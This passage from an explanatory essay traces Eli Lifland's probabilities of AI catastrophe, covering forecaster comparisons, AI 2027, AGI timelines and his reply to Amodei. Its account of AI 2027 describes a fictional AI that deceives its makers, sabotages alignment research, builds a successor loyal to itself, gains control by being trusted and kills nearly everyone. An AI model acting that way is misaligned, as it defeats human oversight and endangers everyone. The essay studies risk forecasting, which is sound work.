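| MacAskill, around 2025 | Existential risk from AI, no date given | 1–10% |
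| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | Existential catastrophe through Carlsmith's six steps by 2070 | 1% |
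| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | median 25%, mean 34% |

Lifland's estimate of 30 percent by 2070 was the third highest of the twelve reviewers' estimates, after those of Soares and Kokotajlo. The median was about 3 percent. The reviewers had read the same report and answered much the same question, but their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of nearly four million.

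The Good Judgment review gives the most useful comparison because it used Carlsmith's steps. For timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, the superforecasters' combined figures were 80, 90 and 58 percent, which multiply to 42 percent, close to the 44 percent from Lifland's figures for 2070. For the last three steps, the superforecasters gave 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent, while Lifland gave 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to 68 percent. The superforecasters also thought alignment would probably be difficult, but they thought people would almost certainly stay in control.

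The superforecasters first worked alone, and the median of their totals was 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1 percent after they discussed the question, more superforecasters joined, and all had a chance to update. Carlsmith moved only a little towards them because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

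The tournament's organisers faced the same difficulty, since nobody will know the outcomes for decades. For the later dates, they scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did well gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. This would be a serious reason to prefer low estimates if people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the distant future, but there is little evidence on whether they are. The superforecasters beat the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known better.

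The tournament's extinction figures also exclude takeovers that leave people alive. Lifland's number for extinction would be below about 18 percent, though probably still well above the experts' 3 percent. Timing explains some of the remaining gap. Among the superforecasters who also answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent. In the survey, they gave a median of 1 percent on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070.

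The summit attendees came much closer to Lifland's figure, but their question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment. Some said disempowerment isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Most of the attendees also work on these dangers, which people tend to do only if they already think the dangers are serious. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

More discussion might not bring the two sides together. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked concerned and sceptical forecasters which future evidence would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the concerned group mostly chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that would change one group's view would often not change the other's. The groups disagreed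 less about longer periods, so part of their dispute was about when a disaster might come.

### Whether to publish such numbers

A commenter on Lifland's review of MacAskill's book, posting as jtm, thought that publishing credences on very speculative subjects can do harm, because people anchor on a shaky guess and cite it instead of doing their own analysis. His example was Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century.

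Lifland agreed that this was a substantial drawback. He had seen people take the numbers in one of his earlier posts more seriously than he intended. But he thought publishing such numbers had large benefits, and that people should keep doing it but change how they treat the numbers. He suggested that authors state how easily their estimates could change, point out how much other reasonable people disagree, revise their numbers in public, and ask others not to cite an estimate that is too fragile.

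His own review is good evidence for publishing the individual probabilities. A reader could find the missing 0.8 only because the review listed all six. MacAskill, by contrast, indirectly gave his view on when transformative AI would arrive in an endnote, which Lifland missed at first, so he had more trouble working out where they disagreed.

The amount of anchoring is harder to judge. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah guarded against it by estimating the probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, he reported getting 3 percent, and he later thought about 4 percent was better. Both are close to Carlsmith's 5 percent, so two people can arrive at similar numbers without one copying the other. The Good Judgment superforecasters reviewed a report that contained the 5 percent estimate, and most ended up far below it.

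But these people worked through the argument themselves, and jtm was worried about people who don't. Lifland's remedies help them only if people who repeat the number also repeat the caveats. He followed most of his own advice by giving a range, naming people who disagreed and correcting his mistake in public. Although he put the 10 to 90 percent range in the same sentence as the 35 percent, anyone quoting him can still leave the range out.

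## What he has said since 2023

### The interview of February 2023

Lifland gave a new probability of catastrophe about four months after he reviewed the Carlsmith report. Ozzie Gooen, who also works on forecasting, published a conversation with him on 4 February 2023, titled *Eli Lifland, on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*. Lifland repeated the two figures from his review, 30 percent by 2070 for misaligned AI and 35 to 40 percent for an AI catastrophe of any kind. He then said he might revise them slightly, to "maybe like 35% or 40% now, just for the intent misalignment branch".

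That branch excludes deliberate misuse of AI. Lifland was less sure where to put "structural" catastrophes, slow disasters that nobody can trace to one actor or system, so the event he was estimating isn't precisely defined.

The new range of 35 to 40 percent revised his estimate for 2070, and he mentioned no other deadline. The probability by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability by 2070, so his well-known estimate of 35 percent by 2100 had probably risen too. He did not go through the six steps again, and he said he didn't think much about the specific numbers.

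Lifland agreed with Gooen that estimates of 10 percent and 90 percent would often lead to the same decisions. He thought the final number often had little value, and that Carlsmith's report was useful mainly because other people could build on it. Samotsvety had spent a month or two trying different ways of breaking down the risk and hadn't finished. Lifland also wanted more people to write concrete stories of how a takeover might happen, and he wasn't sure anyone could usefully put probabilities on them yet.

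There is no known newer probability of takeover or existential catastrophe from Lifland for the rest of 2023 or for 2024, 2025 or 2026, though he may have given one in a podcast or a comment thread. His later work is relevant to the 2022 estimate mostly for what he says about the individual steps.

### How Wikipedia came to list 35–40 percent

In August 2025, Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed Lifland at "c. 35–40%", citing Gooen's interview, and described him as a co-author of *AI 2027*. Lifland mentions a range of 35 to 40 percent twice in that interview, once for any catastrophe caused by AI and once for misalignment alone, so the entry could come from either.

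The table in Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* had no column for the event each estimate referred to or the date it was made. Lifland's number was two and a half years old, but a reader would naturally have taken it as the current view of someone who had just helped write *AI 2027*. According to the same article, people criticise p(doom) figures for leaving out details like these. By March 2026, the article no longer included him.

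Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was listed in the same table at 70 to 80 percent, the range Lifland had given for him in 2023. The two men's numbers are easy to confuse. The front page of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at first showed Lifland's results because he was its first author, and journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's although the graphs were labeled as Lifland's. Lifland explained on AXRP that the project switched to showing Kokotajlo's results.

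### What AI 2027 implies

*AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2027, its AI has nearly automated programming. China steals the model, which makes the race between the two countries closer. AI systems improve their successors, going from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year.

Alignment fails gradually. At first the AI learns to say things that sound good instead of things that are right. Later it develops drives that its makers don't want and only partly manage to train out. Eventually it deliberately deceives its makers. The company finds signs that an AI called Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks a memo about them to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

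The story then has two endings. In the race ending, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, the AI systems spread through the company and the government, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design. The new design works, but nobody in the story could have been confident that it would.

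Lifland and his co-authors thought misalignment and the race ending were more likely. They wrote a second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. Lifland said on AXRP that they had tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took more than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

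The scenario reflects a team's judgement, so Lifland need not put misaligned takeover above 50 percent himself. Asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, he said it was probably just their median view going in. If three authors put the probability of misalignment at 40, 60 and 80 percent, for example, the median is 60, so they would write about a misaligned AI even though one of them thinks alignment will probably succeed.

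The race ending also depends on everything that happens before the vote. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than Lifland does, gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If takeover followed in, for example, 70 percent of those cases, they would contribute 14 percentage points to the total probability of takeover. The rest would have to come from cases where AGI arrives later, when governments and alignment research might be quite different.

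The authors tried to avoid a story that was too normal, so they did not simply pick the most likely event at each point. Lifland gave the example of something very strange that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. The authors also had to choose some details they thought unlikely, such as Agent-4's exact goals. Lifland recalled giving those goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

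The scenario is more informative about how he thinks a takeover would happen. Agent-4 never escapes from OpenBrain. Lifland credits Kokotajlo with the idea that an AI would stay inside the company, and finds it convincing because the leading companies own most of the computing power, so an escaped AI would fall behind the ones that stayed. An AI that stays can become so useful that the company, and then the government, lets it make the decisions. He puts the scenario's point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies.

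This path doesn't match the order of Carlsmith's six steps, in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage and then disempowers humanity. In the race ending, humanity loses control before the major damage begins. In 2022, Lifland argued that disempowerment had a high probability because an AI able to do that much harm would be close to able to take over. If AI systems gain control by being trusted, there may be no accident on that scale to learn from, and people would have to act on subtler signs like those in the leaked memo.

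### "Generally confused" about alignment

AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026, but they must have recorded it early in the year. Lifland describes the team's next scenario as unfinished, although the AI Futures Project published it on 9 July, and he presents as his latest some forecasts that the project later revised, on 2 April.

Speaking only for himself, Lifland said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. He had worked on a very simple model in which the probability of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use going full speed on capabilities, and on the quality of its leaders' and alignment team's decisions. He gave no equation or results.

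He didn't think a more elaborate version would help much without better estimates of how likely a given training process is to produce each goal an AI might end up with, which are harder to make. He would start with one specific process that might lead to AGI and list the goals it could feasibly produce. He would then ask how strongly developers can select among those goals by changing the training data, retraining the AI when they catch it misbehaving, or accepting slower progress in return for a safer design.

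With that in place, he could simulate the whole course of development many times, tracking at each step the AI's actual goals, its test results and what people believe about it. He thought the simulation wouldn't be very useful without it, and he was not sure he had the right skills to build it.

Lifland's confusion is about the difficulty of alignment, to which he gave 75 percent in 2022. It is consistent with his earlier remark that more thought could move his total anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, and it doesn't mean he has withdrawn the 75 percent or changed it to 50.

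In 2022, Lifland argued that if one developer failed at alignment, others probably would too. He sounded less sure on AXRP, where he said he was "pretty uncertain" how correlated success or failure would be across companies, and how similar the goals of different AI systems would be. He also now expects a closer race than the one in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals.

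It isn't obvious whether this should raise or lower his estimate. With several companies and less correlation between their outcomes, at least one is more likely to build a misaligned AI, but another is also more likely to have an aligned AI that can help contain it.

### Extinction after a takeover

On AXRP, Lifland put the chance of extinction after a takeover below 50 percent and said that many of the authors had put it close to 50 percent when they wrote *AI 2027*. So he helped write an ending in which almost everyone dies, even though he didn't think that a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone.

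This is compatible with his 2022 estimate of a 95 percent chance that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. If 45 percent of takeovers ended in extinction and 95 percent were existential catastrophes, then in half of all takeovers people would survive in a world that had lost most of its potential.

His main reason for expecting survivors also supports the higher number. An AI that spares people because keeping them alive takes few resources would not need to give them more than a tiny share of what it controls, or a say in anything else. His views would conflict only if he also expected the AI to leave humanity a large part of the future. He also mentioned that the AI might kill people but scan their brains first. That would count as extinction only if a brain scan does not count as a survivor.

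### When he expects AGI

In his 2022 calculation, Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 80 percent. Since then he has mostly given a median, the year by which he thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. In 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out, his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. Working on the scenario's forecasts led him to move it earlier, to about 2031, partly because of new measurements by the research group METR of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. He later pushed it back.

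| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | about 2031 | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2032 | 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2035 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | earlier by a similar amount to Kokotajlo's | mid-2028 |

An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the early 2026 forecasts, AGI means AI that beats the top human experts at practically every cognitive task. In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A change of that size would put Lifland's median for an automated coder around 2030 or 2031.

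Lifland still expected slower AI progress than Kokotajlo did. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's boost to programmers' productivity was growing. Survey data from Anthropic implied that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher who thought growth was slower.

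Lifland also described the spread of his early 2026 forecast, which is more informative about the chance of AGI by 2100 than his medians in the 2030s. He gave an automated coder roughly a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 75 percent chance by about 2040, and he usually expected AGI to follow in a little over a year. In 2022, he had given APS-AI only a 65 percent chance by 2070. The milestones differ, but he would probably give the first of the six steps a higher probability today.

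As an illustration, take his 2022 calculation for 2100, raise the first step from 80 to 95 percent and leave the other five alone:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.41

This 41 percent, which is not Lifland's figure, shows that the dates alone could not change the result very much. Even if APS-AI were certain to arrive by 2100, the product would be only 44 percent.

The other steps would probably change as well. Lifland thinks that if automated programming arrives soon, superintelligence is likely to follow quickly, because both would be signs that AI needs less computing power and research than expected. His median estimate for the time between automated programming and superintelligence was two years, with about a one in five chance of more than ten. A faster transition makes disempowerment more likely because people have less time to react to warnings and correct their mistakes.

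### AI 2040 and the reply to Amodei

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, which Lifland wrote with Kokotajlo and four others, recommends what governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes this scenario only as plausible enough to aim for, so neither the date nor the good outcome is a forecast. Lifland had explained on AXRP that the team wanted to show what would give a very high chance of success, whereas the better ending of *AI 2027* was a narrow success. Any probability of takeover in such a world would assume that governments had followed the plan, so it could not replace his 2022 estimate, which made no such assumption.

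Lifland stated his views on slowing AI development most plainly in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which he posted on 1 December 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay on the subject the day before. Lifland read Amodei as suggesting that the right choices within the United States could make the risk "very small". Speaking for his team, he replied that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate that agreement.

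He also doubted that anyone was a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. In 2022, AI's help with alignment research had been his biggest hope. He may still think it improves the odds, but he now calls the companies' plans for it "nebulous".

Lifland and his colleagues estimated how much delay Amodei's proposals would cause. Anthropic had postponed a training run by six weeks, and they estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If the company also waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and kept doing so as AI advanced, they estimated that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

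None of these statements implies a particular probability of takeover. People who put the risk at 10 percent and people who put it at 70 percent could both agree that making it very small would take years.
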